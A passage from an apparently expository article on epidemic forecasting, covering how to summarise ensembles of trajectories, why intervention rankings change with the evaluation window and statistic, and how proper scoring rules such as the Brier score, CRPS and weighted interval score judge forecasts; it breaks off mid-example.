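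Perez-Diaz and colleagues instead describe first passage with a survival function, which gives the probability that no crossing has happened by each date. For the original five trajectories, this probability is 1 in week 1, falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 over the next four weeks, and stays at 0.2 in week 6. With the intervention, it would stop falling at 0.6 in week 3.

Separate daily distributions are enough to calculate the *average* time above a level, because this is the sum of the daily probabilities. In the example, it is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 weeks. But the same weekly probabilities also fit a forecast in which one epidemic in five overfills the hospital for all four weeks and the others never do. A hospital might cope with one overfull week by postponing operations, but not with four.

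### Mapping long runs of admissions

Juul and colleagues combine size and duration in a map. For each number of days $x$ and each level $y$, they count the curves that have at least $x$ consecutive days with $y$ or more admissions, then divide by the total number of curves. If half the curves have 20 or more consecutive days with at least 300 admissions, the map's value at that point is 50%. The curves can also have unequal weights, in which case the value is the share of the total weight. Applied to patients needing beds in the hospital example, the method gives this table:

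| Patients needing a bed | At least 1 week | At least 2 weeks in a row | At least 3 weeks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 70 or more | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| 100 or more | 80% | 0% | 0% |

For the worst-case Danish ensemble, the map showed a less than 50% chance of at least one day with 200 or more admissions. The chance of at least 40 consecutive days with 400 or more was below 1%. If the 500 curves have equal weight, fewer than five of them met that condition, so the estimate is rough.

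The map has no dates, so a planner can't use it to decide when to hire extra staff. It also counts only unbroken runs, so a 20-day period of high admissions with a one-day dip in the middle appears as two shorter runs. This matters little for smooth curves like the Danish ones, which came from a model without random variation, but it could matter a lot in an ensemble with day-to-day noise.

### Curve box plots

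Juul and colleagues also propose replacing the daily band with a curve box plot. This plot ranks whole curves from most to least central, keeps the most central half, and shades the area between the highest and lowest of those curves on each date. Juul and colleagues offer several ways to rank the curves.

In the all-or-nothing ranking, a computer picks curves from the ensemble at random, 50 in one of the Danish examples, and finds the area they span. Every curve in the ensemble that stays inside this area on all dates gets a point. After 100 rounds, the curves with the most points are the most central. Juul and colleagues note that this ranking penalises curves with an unusual shape.

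The ranking breaks down when only the timing is uncertain, because a curve that is the highest on even one day can stay inside the area only if it is one of the curves drawn. On Transmithaca, epidemics with different start dates are each the highest on their own peak day, so the ranking would depend entirely on which curves the computer happened to draw. In the hospital example, if we draw three trajectories at a time, A, B, C and D each have a 0.6 chance of a point, while E has a 0.8 chance because it also lies between A and D. E, the only trajectory without a bed shortage, is therefore the most central.

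The weighted ranking instead gives a curve credit for each date on which it lies inside the area. Some dates can count more than others. In one Danish example, the credit halves every seven days because near-term forecasts tend to be more accurate. The first four weeks of a five-month forecast then account for about 94% of the available credit, so a peak in August has almost no effect on a curve's rank.

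Nagy, Mrkvička and Elías (2024) show in *Which depth to use to construct functional boxplots?* that when a method gives every date equal weight, a curve that is extreme for a short period can still rank as central and stretch the box. They tested a popular version on 100 ordinary curves, 10 that were extreme for short periods and 10 that were mildly unusual throughout. The 10 mildly unusual curves ranked lowest, yet all of them lay completely inside the box around the top-ranked half. In their simulations, the box also grew wider as they added curves, so a forecaster could get a wider band just by running the model more times.

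Nagy and colleagues argue that any curve ranked below every curve used to draw the box should leave the box somewhere. They prove that, under mild conditions, only rankings based on each curve's most extreme moment guarantee this. Band depth, a close relative of the all-or-nothing ranking, does not. *Comparison of non-parametric global envelopes* (2020) describes the basic ranking of this kind, which ranks the curves on every date and keeps each curve's most extreme rank, along with several refinements for breaking ties. But this approach also makes E the most central trajectory in the hospital example, because E is never the highest or lowest, while A, B, C and D are each the highest in one week.

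Juul and colleagues' remaining option is to rank curves by a feature such as peak size, treating curves with the median peak as the most central. In the hospital example, the median peak is 120, so A, B, C and D tie for first and E comes last. The box around those four reaches the correct peak of 120, but it stays there from week 2 to week 5, although no trajectory stays that high for more than a week. E also lies entirely inside the box despite being ranked last. Juul and colleagues say the merits of the different rankings still need thorough investigation. For a question about peak size alone, a histogram of the peaks is simpler and doesn't require a ranking.

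In *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean*, Tomo, Tamano and Yoneoka (2026) look for one representative curve instead of a band. They shift the curves in time to line up their peaks before averaging, and require the result to obey part of the underlying epidemic model. They applied this to six COVID-19 curves based on parameters from different research groups, with peaks ranging from about day 50 to after day 500. The ordinary daily mean and median had several low peaks, while the consensus curves had a single peak at around day 130. A consensus curve has a more realistic shape, but it no longer shows the disagreement about timing and has no probabilities attached. It also depends on the type of average used, as the median-type curve implied that people were infectious for 3.6 days and the mean-type curve 7.1 days.

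### Bands for the whole path

Another approach is to widen the band until it has the stated probability of containing the whole trajectory. *GET* (2019) presents software for this and calls such a band a global envelope. The weekly band in the hospital example contains three of the five values each week, but only E stays inside it for all six weeks.

*Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) measures the same gap for estimates of a treatment's effect at eight horizons. 95% bands computed separately for each horizon contained the whole curve only about 63–68% of the time. Containing the whole curve 95% of the time required bands 40% wider, extending about 2.75 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96.

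To build a whole-path band from an ensemble, Perez-Diaz and colleagues first choose a centre $m_k$ and a typical spread $s_k$ for each date, such as the mean and the standard deviation. For each trajectory, they find its largest deviation from the centre, measured in units of the spread:

$$d = \max_k \frac{|y_k - m_k|}{s_k}.$$

For a 90% band, they choose $c$ so that 90% of trajectories have $d \le c$, and draw the band from $m_k - c\,s_k$ to $m_k + c\,s_k$. In the hospital example, if we use the median as $m_k$ and set every $s_k$ to 1, the five trajectories' largest deviations are 70, 60, 60, 70 and 10 patients. A band containing three of the five whole trajectories must therefore extend 60 patients either side of the median, from 0 to 120 in weeks 3 and 4.

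The stated coverage is correct only if the model is correct. Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend checking the coverage on held-out data and adjusting the width if necessary. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) sets the width of its bands from the largest error over 96 time steps in earlier forecasts. With a 90% target, the bands contained 88.3–89.5% of whole trajectories across four forecasting models. Scaling the errors differently raised this to 90.0–90.2% but made the bands 17–21% wider.

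Whole-path bands give only limited information about crossings. If the top of a 95% band stays below a hospital's capacity all winter, the chance of a shortage is at most 5%. If the top goes above capacity, the chance could be 1% or 90%, and the planner has to count the trajectories that exceed capacity to estimate it.

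## Why does the better intervention change with the target window and the metric?

A planner who has complete trajectories still has to choose a target window and a statistic. Changing the window can reverse the ranking of two interventions because they act at different speeds. Changing the statistic can reverse the ranking only if each intervention is better than the other at preventing outbreaks of some sizes.

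### The vaccination case study

Boudreau and colleagues compare campaigns that vaccinate people at generations 4, 6, 8 and 10. Six targeted campaigns vaccinate the best-connected 0.1%, 0.25%, 0.5%, 0.75%, 1% or 1.25% of the population in each round. Two random campaigns vaccinate 3% or 5%. Targeting is slower in this scenario because finding the well-connected people takes time. The critical level is 500 cases and the tail probability is 1 in 10,000.

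At generation 5, after a single round, the targeted campaigns of 0.5% and 0.75% did better than 3% random vaccination and worse than 5% random vaccination on all four statistics. By generation 10, the targeted campaigns of 0.75%, 1% and 1.25% did better than both random campaigns on all four. Four rounds of the 0.75% targeted campaign use enough doses for 3% of the population, compared with 20% for the 5% random campaign. The smallest targeted campaign, at 0.1%, did worse than both random campaigns on every statistic.

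The preferred campaign depends on the window, but the case study offers much less evidence that it depends on the statistic. Although Boudreau and colleagues list the statistic as a separate influence on the ranking, all four statistics agree on the ranking at each date in their example, which compares the 0.75% targeted campaign with 5% random vaccination. The only hint of disagreement is their remark that targeting at 0.1% or 0.25% did worse than 5% random vaccination on "almost all" the measures at generation 10. Targeting at 0.1% did worse on all of them, so the exception must be at 0.25%, but they don't name the statistic.

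Random vaccination leads early because, in the equations, it reduces transmission starting with people infected in generation 3, while targeted vaccination changes only the contacts of people infected in generation 4 or later. If both campaigns took effect in the same way, targeting should lead from the start. With the geometric contact distribution, vaccinating the best-connected 0.75% lowers the average number of remaining contacts by about 14%, while vaccinating 5% at random blocks only 5% of transmissions.

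This difference is enough to produce a reversal. If the transmission rate is four times the recovery rate, the equations give an expected total of 92 cases by generation 5 with 5% random vaccination and 104 with 0.75% targeting. By generation 10, the totals are about 3,600 and 2,900. The difference can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same calculation makes 3% random vaccination slightly better than 0.75% targeting at generation 5, and Boudreau and colleagues found the opposite. Their simulations tested both strategies at 0.5% per round, so they don't show whether this reversal would also occur in a more detailed model.

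### How a slower measure overtakes a faster one

The ranking of two interventions can reverse even in an ordinary model. Suppose an outbreak has 10 new cases when two measures become available. A fast, weak measure immediately limits growth in new cases to a factor of 1.6 per generation. With a slow, strong measure, new cases keep doubling for two generations and then hold steady.

| Generation | New cases, fast and weak | New cases, slow and strong | Total, fast and weak | Total, slow and strong |
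|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 20 | 16.0 | 20 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 40 | 41.6 | 60 |
| 3 | 41.0 | 40 | 82.6 | 100 |
| 4 | 65.5 | 40 | 148.1 | 140 |
| 5 | 104.9 | 40 | 253.0 | 180 |

The totals exclude the first 10 cases. The fast measure's total is 17.4 cases lower than the slow measure's after three generations, but 8.1 higher after four. The slow measure has fewer new cases one generation before it has the lower total, because it first has to make up for its extra early cases. A department that tracks new cases would therefore switch its preference sooner than one that tracks the running total.

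The second ranking can change again. *After the honeymoon, the divorce* (Hollingsworth, Okamoto and Lloyd, 2020) modelled a disease that was always present in a population of a million, and a control measure that halved transmission for a year and then stopped. It divided the cumulative cases since control began by the number that would have occurred without the measure. This ratio fell towards zero while infections were rare. But fewer people had caught the disease and become immune, so a large outbreak followed about 18 months after control began and raised the ratio to about 1.4. The ratio stayed above 1 for roughly two years, then oscillated and approached 1. Depending on the date, an evaluator could conclude that the measure prevented nearly all cases, caused many extra ones or made little difference.

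Hollingsworth and colleagues found the same pattern in several models when the control measure did not itself confer immunity, but not with vaccines. They also warn that a ratio does not show the number of cases. A ratio of 1.1 after ten years represents far more extra cases than 1.1 after one year, and a ratio just below 1 after many years can still represent a large benefit.

Differences in evaluation dates may also explain why published studies disagree about early lockdowns. *Geometric approach for non pharmaceutical interventions in epidemiology* (Evain and Loeb, 2023) compares two temporary sets of restrictions. One lasts six weeks and lowers the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, to 0.7. The other lasts four weeks and lowers it only to 0.8, but is better timed. The longer, stricter restrictions appear better after 26 weeks, but the shorter, milder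 ones leave fewer people infected in the long run. Evain and Loeb compare an early, intensive intervention to an interest-free loan, which helps until it must be repaid.

The long-run comparison assumes an infinite time horizon with no vaccine or new treatment. If a vaccine arrives in week 27, the people who avoided infection until then may never catch the disease, so the early advantage may persist. The model also assumes that immunity lasts and the virus doesn't mutate.

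### When to start a one-off intervention

The best date to start an intervention depends on the goal. In *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021) studied interventions that a government can use only once and for a short time. In their main example, each infected person initially infects an average of 2.5 others, and the intervention prevents 80% of transmissions for twice the length of a typical infection.

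Starting restrictions immediately delays the epidemic the most, but almost everybody is still susceptible when the restrictions end, so nearly the same epidemic follows later. Starting them near the peak reduces total infections the most. By then, about 60% of people have caught the disease, and the number of current infections would soon fall even without restrictions. But so many people are infectious at the peak that, without restrictions, they would infect many others while the epidemic shrinks. Restrictions prevent much of this overshoot.

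Di Lauro and colleagues explain that, to keep the peak as low as possible, the intervention should begin when the number of current infections equals the peak of the rebound that will follow. Starting earlier makes the rebound larger, and starting later allows a larger first wave.

An idealised version makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose the intervention ends nearly all current infections and prevents new ones while it lasts, but a few infections remain to restart the epidemic. If $R_0$ is the number of infections per case at the outset, the standard formulas give

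$$I_{\text{start}} + I_{\text{rebound}} = 1 - \frac{1+\ln R_0}{R_0},$$

where $I_{\text{start}}$ is the share of people infected at the start of the intervention and $I_{\text{rebound}}$ is the share infected at the peak of the rebound. The right-hand side is the peak without any intervention, which is 23% when $R_0$ is 2.5. The lowest possible peak is half of that, with two waves of equal height.

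| Start of the idealised intervention | Highest share infected at once | Share ever infected |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 23% | 89% |
| At the first cases | 23%, but later | 89% |
| When 21% have caught the disease | 12% | 83% |
| When 60% have caught the disease | 23% | 60% |

A hospital manager would choose the third row, and somebody trying to minimise total infections would choose the fourth. If a good treatment were about to arrive, the second row would be best.

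A stronger intervention doesn't remove the conflict. *Mitigation Strategies for Pandemic Influenza A* (2011) finds that when an intervention has a fixed start and lasts 12 weeks, an intermediate strength can give the smallest final epidemic, because a very strong intervention leaves more people susceptible when it ends. *Interplay between evolutionary and epidemic time scales challenges the outcome of control* (2026) finds that long interventions can lower or delay the main peak while total infections remain high.

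These starting dates are also hard to meet exactly. According to *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (2020), a perfectly timed short intervention works better than a weak one that lasts throughout the epidemic, but even a slightly mistimed one is far worse. Using both makes the timing less critical. A planner comparing a short lockdown with long-term mask use should therefore include several possible starting dates in the forecast.

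The best date to intervene can also differ between places. Di Lauro and colleagues simulated nine loosely connected communities whose epidemics peaked at different times. In one example, timing the intervention separately for each community cut the share of people ever infected from 75% to 63%. A single starting date for all nine was less effective because some epidemics had ended before others began.

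### When the statistics have to agree

On a single date, there is a simple test of whether the statistics can disagree. Let $S_X$ and $S_Y$ be the numbers of cases under interventions X and Y. X has stochastic dominance over Y if

$$P(S_X \ge x) \le P(S_Y \ge x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

In words, X is no more likely than Y to reach any given number of cases. If we plot these probabilities against $x$, the curve for X never rises above the curve for Y.

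If X dominates, it does at least as well on every threshold probability, because the threshold probability at a critical level $c$ is the height of the curve at $c$.

The expected count is the sum of all the heights:

$$E[S] = \sum_{x=1}^{\infty} P(S \ge x).$$

This works because an outbreak of 7 cases contributes once for each level from 1 to 7. If every term for X is no larger than the matching term for Y, X's sum can't be larger than Y's.

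If Y's worst-case bound at tail probability $p$ is $b$, then $P(S_Y > b) \le p$, and by dominance $P(S_X > b) \le p$ too. X's bound is the smallest count that $S_X$ exceeds with probability at most $p$, so it can't be above $b$. Expected shortfall averages these bounds over all tail probabilities up to $p$, so X's expected shortfall can't be above Y's either.

The probability of no improvement obeys the rule as well, if both interventions face the same independent baseline. We can rewrite Boudreau and colleagues' formula as

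$$\mathcal{P}_{worse} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \psi_i\,P(S \ge i),$$

where $\psi_i$ is the baseline's probability of $i$ cases. This is an average of the heights of the curve, with the baseline's probabilities as weights.

So if one intervention dominates the other, it ranks at least as high on all these statistics. If two of the statistics rank the interventions in strictly opposite orders, the two curves must cross. When the curves cross, some pair of critical levels will give opposite rankings, but the statistics a planner has chosen may still give the same one.

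In the earlier example with outbreaks of 10, 100 or 600 cases, the curves for interventions A and B do cross:

| Probability of at least | 100 cases | 600 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Intervention A | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Intervention B | 0.10 | 0.10 |

That is why B has the lower expected count and A has the lower probability of 500 or more cases. Both dominate the baseline, so a planner can say, without choosing a statistic, that either is at least as good as doing nothing. However, dominance applies to one date at a time, so one campaign can dominate at generation 5 and the other at generation 10.

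### Which curves cross

Boudreau and colleagues plot the probability of each exact number of cases, and these plots can seem to contradict the statistics. Weaker interventions give flatter distributions, with less probability at low counts and more at high ones, so doing nothing can look better at low counts.

But two different distributions of exact counts always cross somewhere. Each adds up to 1, so neither can be lower everywhere. The two-generation outbreak shows why this is harmless. The intervention makes exactly 3 cases more likely and exactly 7 less likely, so the plots cross. The probabilities of reaching each level do not:

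| Probability of at least | 3 cases | 5 cases | 7 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Intervention | 0.5 | 0.21875 | 0.03125 |

The intervention dominates, and every statistic favours it or gives a tie. Boudreau and colleagues say that the distributions for random and targeted vaccination could cross beyond 400 cases, outside the range of their plots. To learn whether the statistics could disagree about those two campaigns, we would need to compare each campaign's total probability of at least a given number of cases, for every such number.

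Those totals can cross when one intervention makes outcomes more variable than another. Epidemiologists use a dispersion parameter, $k$, to describe how unevenly a disease spreads. When $k$ is small, a few people cause most of the infections and many infect nobody. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives a 24% chance that an outbreak survives if each case infects an average of 3 people and $k$ is 0.16. The chance would be 94% if infections followed a Poisson distribution with the same average.

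Both diseases have the same expected count in each generation, but fewer outbreaks of the uneven disease survive, so those that do must be larger. In later generations, these surviving outbreaks average about four times the overall mean. The uneven disease is therefore less likely to reach 20 cases but more likely to reach a very high count. Two interventions that leave the same average number of infections per case can differ in the same way, for example if one prevents large gatherings and the other reduces everyone's transmission equally.

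The average and the worst case can also move in opposite directions at the end of an epidemic. Parag (2021) calculates how long after the last observed case an authority must wait to declare an epidemic over with a chosen level of confidence (*Sub-spreading events limit the reliable elimination of heterogeneous epidemics*). More uneven transmission shortens the average wait but lengthens the worst-case wait. Parag then compares control strategies that leave the same average number of infections per case. He finds that preventing the events that infect few people or none makes the end of a shrinking epidemic most predictable, although he accepts that this may be difficult in practice. At that stage, targeting superspreading has little advantage over measures applied to everyone.

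Uncertainty about the future can create the same conflict. *When should lockdown be implemented?* (Doyle, Cumming and colleagues, 2024) compares four strategies that tighten and relax restrictions at different levels of hospital occupancy. Its cost measure combines hospitalisations with the burden of restrictions, and the arrival date and coverage of a future vaccine are drawn from probability distributions. Under an optimistic distribution, with moderate weight on hospitalisations, the strictest strategy did well on expected cost and on the probability of having the lowest cost. It did worse on the 95th percentile of cost, because a late vaccine prolonged the burden of restrictions considerably.

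The window also changed the ranking of the four strategies. Over 360 days, either of two strategies could be best, depending on the weight given to hospitalisations. Over longer periods, any of the four could be best. Doyle and colleagues also found that reducing hospital capacity from 1,250 patients to 1,000 ruled out two of the strategies, because their first waves peaked at 1,052 patients.

### Choosing a window

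The target window is easiest to choose when the decision sets a date. If a city will open another hospital ward in six weeks, it needs to know the risk of a shortage before then. If a vaccine order is due in autumn, the city can compare cumulative cases up to the delivery date and include the vaccine in any longer forecast. An arbitrary date, such as day 100, may fall just before a rebound.

When the date is uncertain, a planner can give each possible date a weight. Suppose that, in the example of the fast and slow measures, a treatment will end the outbreak after either three or four generations. If $\pi$ is the probability that it takes four, the expected totals are

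$$82.6 + 65.5\pi \quad \text{and} \quad 100 + 40\pi.$$

The two measures lead to the same expected number of cases when $\pi$, the planner's probability that the treatment will take the extra generation, is about 0.68. The slow, strong measure is better only when $\pi$ is higher than that. At $\pi = 0.5$, the fast measure is better, with 115.3 expected cases compared with 120 for the slow one.

The same averaging works for threshold probabilities but not for worst-case bounds. Suppose an outbreak will have exactly 100 cases on an early date. On a later date, it will have 100 with probability 0.9 and 600 with probability 0.1. The 5% bounds for the two dates are 100 and 600, which average 350. But if the dates are equally likely, the overall chance of 600 cases is 0.05, so the correct 5% bound is 100. A planner should therefore combine the distributions before calculating the bound.

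Weights can also express a preference for avoiding early cases, perhaps because doctors don't yet know how to treat the disease. These weights differ from probabilities, and a planner should say which kind the calculation uses. Weighting several cumulative totals also implicitly favours early prevention, since a case in generation 1 appears in every later total and a case in generation 10 appears only in the last.

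Forecasters can also report the crossover date and let readers compare it with their own deadline. In the example, the slow measure overtakes the fast one in generation 4. This date can be much less certain than the forecasts. If the slow measure takes three generations to start working instead of two, its totals become 140 after three generations, 220 after four and 300 after five, and it doesn't take the lead until generation 6, two generations later than before. A range of crossover dates under different assumptions is therefore more useful than a single date. There may also be more than one crossover if infections rebound.

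Whichever approach a health department uses, it should choose the deciding comparison before seeing the results. Four statistics at ten generations give 40 possible comparisons, and someone who already favours a campaign can probably find one that supports it. In the vaccination case study, supporters of random vaccination could correctly cite generation 5, and supporters of targeting could correctly cite generation 10. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* (2014), which uses the UK's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic as an example, makes specifying the objective the first step of managing an outbreak and recommends involving everyone with a stake in the decision. For an intervention forecast, that step should include specifying the date, the statistic and any critical level or tail probability. The department can still publish the other comparisons, as long as it has already said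 which one it will use to decide.

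## How is a forecast for a single date scored against what happened?

A planner who chooses the date and the statistic carefully can still pick the wrong intervention if the forecast is poor. We judge forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The best forecaster is the one with the lowest average penalty over many outcomes.

### Proper scoring rules

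Forecasters who know the formula may be tempted to report something other than what they believe. A scoring rule is proper if doing so can't lower their expected penalty. Write $S(F,y)$ for the penalty when the forecast is $F$ and the outcome is $y$. If the forecaster believes the distribution $G$, a proper rule satisfies

$$E_G[S(G,Y)] \le E_G[S(F,Y)]$$

for every alternative $F$, where $E_G$ is the average over outcomes $Y$ drawn from $G$. The rule is strictly proper if every report other than $G$ does worse.

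The Brier score is for events that either happen or don't, such as an outbreak reaching 500 cases. If $p$ is the forecast probability, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty is $(p-y)^2$. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to find a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

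To prove that the score is proper, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p = q$. Honesty is therefore the only best strategy.

The simpler penalty $|p-y|$ lacks this property. Its expected value is $q + (1-2q)p$, which increases with $p$ whenever $q$ is below 0.5. A forecaster who believed that an outbreak had a 0.3 chance of taking hold would minimize the expected penalty by reporting zero.

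The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If two forecasters give an outbreak a 0.3 and a 0.6 probability of taking hold and it dies out, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.36, and their logarithmic scores are 0.36 and 0.92. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is confidently wrong. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.001 to something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1, and a logarithmic score of 6.9. If the forecaster had given it a probability of zero, the logarithmic score would be infinite.

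The CDC's flu forecasting exercise avoided infinite penalties by capping them at 10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, note that this makes the score improper. A forecaster who thinks an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance loses nothing by reporting zero and can move that probability to a more likely outcome.

### A score for each statistic

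When a forecaster reports a single statistic, the expected penalty should be lowest for the true value of that statistic. Absolute error meets this condition for the median but not for the mean. The outbreak that ends at 2 cases with probability 0.7 and at 500 with probability 0.3 has a median of 2 and a mean of 151.4. Under absolute error, reporting the mean has an expected penalty of 209, while reporting the median has one of 149.

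| Statistic reported | Penalty when the outcome is $y$ |
|---|---|
| Expected count $m$ | Squared error, $(m-y)^2$ |
| Worst-case bound $b$ at tail probability $p_t$ | Pinball loss: $2(1-p_t)(y-b)$ if $y$ is above $b$, otherwise $2p_t(b-y)$ |
| Threshold probability $p$ | Brier or logarithmic score |

Expected squared error is lowest when the report equals the mean, because it is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the report and the mean. For the pinball loss, raising the bound by one case adds $2p_t$ to the penalty if the outcome is below the bound and subtracts $2(1-p_t)$ if it is above. These changes cancel in expectation when the probability of exceeding the bound is $p_t$, so the expected loss is lowest at that bound.

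*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) connects the pinball loss to a decision about how much to stock. If each treatment costs $C$ to buy and each patient left without one causes a loss of $L$, the best amount to stock is the worst-case bound at a tail probability of $C/L$. A 5% bound therefore suits a planner who considers the loss from a missing treatment to be 20 times the cost of buying one. The tail probability of 1 in 10,000 in Boudreau and colleagues' vaccination study would imply a loss 10,000 times the cost, and checking such a bound would take thousands of real outbreaks.

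Expected shortfall has no proper score of its own. With a tail probability of 0.05, a forecast of 50 cases for certain has an expected shortfall of 50. So does a forecast of 100 cases with probability 0.025 and none otherwise. If a score made 50 the best report for each forecast, 50 would also be the best report for a fifty-fifty mixture of the two, because the mixture's expected penalty is the average of theirs. But the mixture's expected shortfall is 62.5, so no such score can exist.

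The solution is to score the shortfall $e$ together with the bound $b$. One such score, for positive counts, is

$$\ln e + \frac{1}{e}\left(b + \frac{\max(0,\,y-b)}{p_t}\right).$$

The part in brackets has its lowest average when $b$ is the true bound, whatever the value of $e$, and that average is the true expected shortfall. If $b$ is the true bound, the whole expression has its lowest average when $e$ is the true expected shortfall.

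### Scoring the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the full distribution for a date. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of $z$ or fewer cases, the score is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. For each level $z$, the term inside the integral is the Brier score for the forecast that the count will not exceed $z$. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every possible threshold.

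Suppose the forecast gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 10, 100 and 600 cases, and the outcome is 100.

| Range of $z$ | $F(z)$ | Is the outcome at or below $z$? | Brier score | Width of range | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 | 90 | 22.5 |
| 100 to 600 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 | 500 | 20 |

The Brier score is zero outside these ranges, so the CRPS is 42.5.

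Adding up the pinball losses over all quantiles gives the same answer. The quantiles from 0 to 0.5 are all 10 cases, which is 90 too low, and their losses add up to 22.5. The quantiles from 0.5 to 0.8 are 100, which is right. Those above 0.8 are 600, which is 500 too high, and their losses add up to 20.

A third form, often convenient for an ensemble, is the average distance between the forecast values and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two values drawn independently from the forecast. Here that is 145 − 102.5, or 42.5 again. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. A forecaster who reported only the mean of 155 would score 55, which is worse than the full distribution's 42.5.

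The CRPS would also have been 42.5 if the outcome had been 10 cases, even though the forecast gave 10 a higher probability than 100. The two scores are equal because the forecast gave even odds of the count being above or below any level between 10 and 100. The logarithmic score is different for the two outcomes, with a penalty of 0.69 for 10 cases and 1.20 for 100.

### The weighted interval score

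Many epidemic forecasting hubs collect quantiles instead of full distributions, so they can't calculate the CRPS exactly. They use the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher and colleagues explain for the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Its building block is the score for one central interval, from $l$ to $u$, that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,l-y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,y-u).$$

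A forecaster pays for the width of the interval, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% interval, each case outside costs ten times as much as a case of extra width. The WIS combines $K$ intervals with the median $m$:

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

The US hub used 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. With these weights, the WIS equals the average pinball loss over 23 quantiles (the median and the two ends of each interval). It therefore approximates the CRPS, with slightly more weight on the tails because the hub's quantile levels are closer together there.

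In the example, the WIS is about 36.4 instead of 42.5, because the quantiles crudely describe a distribution with only three possible outcomes. The approximation is much better for realistic forecasts. When Bracher and colleagues scored 26 flu models from the 2016–17 season, the WIS and the CRPS agreed almost perfectly.

Large places dominate an average WIS because errors there involve more cases. Bracher and colleagues think this is reasonable, since forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* instead divides admissions by population to compare regions with the whole country. It also scores only the median and the 50% and 90% intervals, which are what forecast users see.

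The WIS is less suitable when forecasters give probabilities for ranges of outcomes, because calculating it requires guessing how the probability is spread within each range. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) therefore uses the Brier score, the logarithmic score and the CRPS to score bets on flu and measles counts.

Two proper scores can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better. In an example from Bracher and colleagues, one forecast of hospital bed needs has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and 190 patients turn out to need beds. The lower forecast has the better logarithmic score, because its wider spread gave exactly 190 a slightly higher probability. The higher forecast has the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better), because its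 quantiles were closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds with the higher forecast and 118 with the lower, so the WIS makes more sense for this purpose. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements can persist even with unlimited data.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to judge forecasters after disasters. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public about the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use the case to introduce a statistical problem. If we score forecasts only when an extreme event has occurred, always predicting a calamity becomes a good strategy.

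One simulation generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part forecasters could know in advance and a larger random part. An ideal forecaster used the known part correctly. A second forecaster ignored it and always gave the long-run distribution. A third, the "extremist", shifted the ideal forecast upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
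|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes were high partly by chance, and the extremist's constant exaggeration made up for the part nobody could have predicted. Judging forecasters only on the highest outcomes is less misleading when outcomes are highly predictable.

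The same thing happens if we score every forecast but multiply its penalty by a weight that depends on the outcome. A forecaster then does best by multiplying each believed probability by the weight for that outcome and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If only outbreaks of 500 or more cases counted, somebody who believed the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 forecast would do best to report 600 cases with certainty.

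The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this by attaching the weight to the threshold $z$ instead of the outcome:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

It remains proper because it is a weighted sum of Brier scores. To focus on large outbreaks, we can set $w(z)$ to 1 at 500 cases or more and 0 below. Suppose an honest forecaster gives 600 cases the correct probability of 0.2, while another exaggerates it to 0.6.

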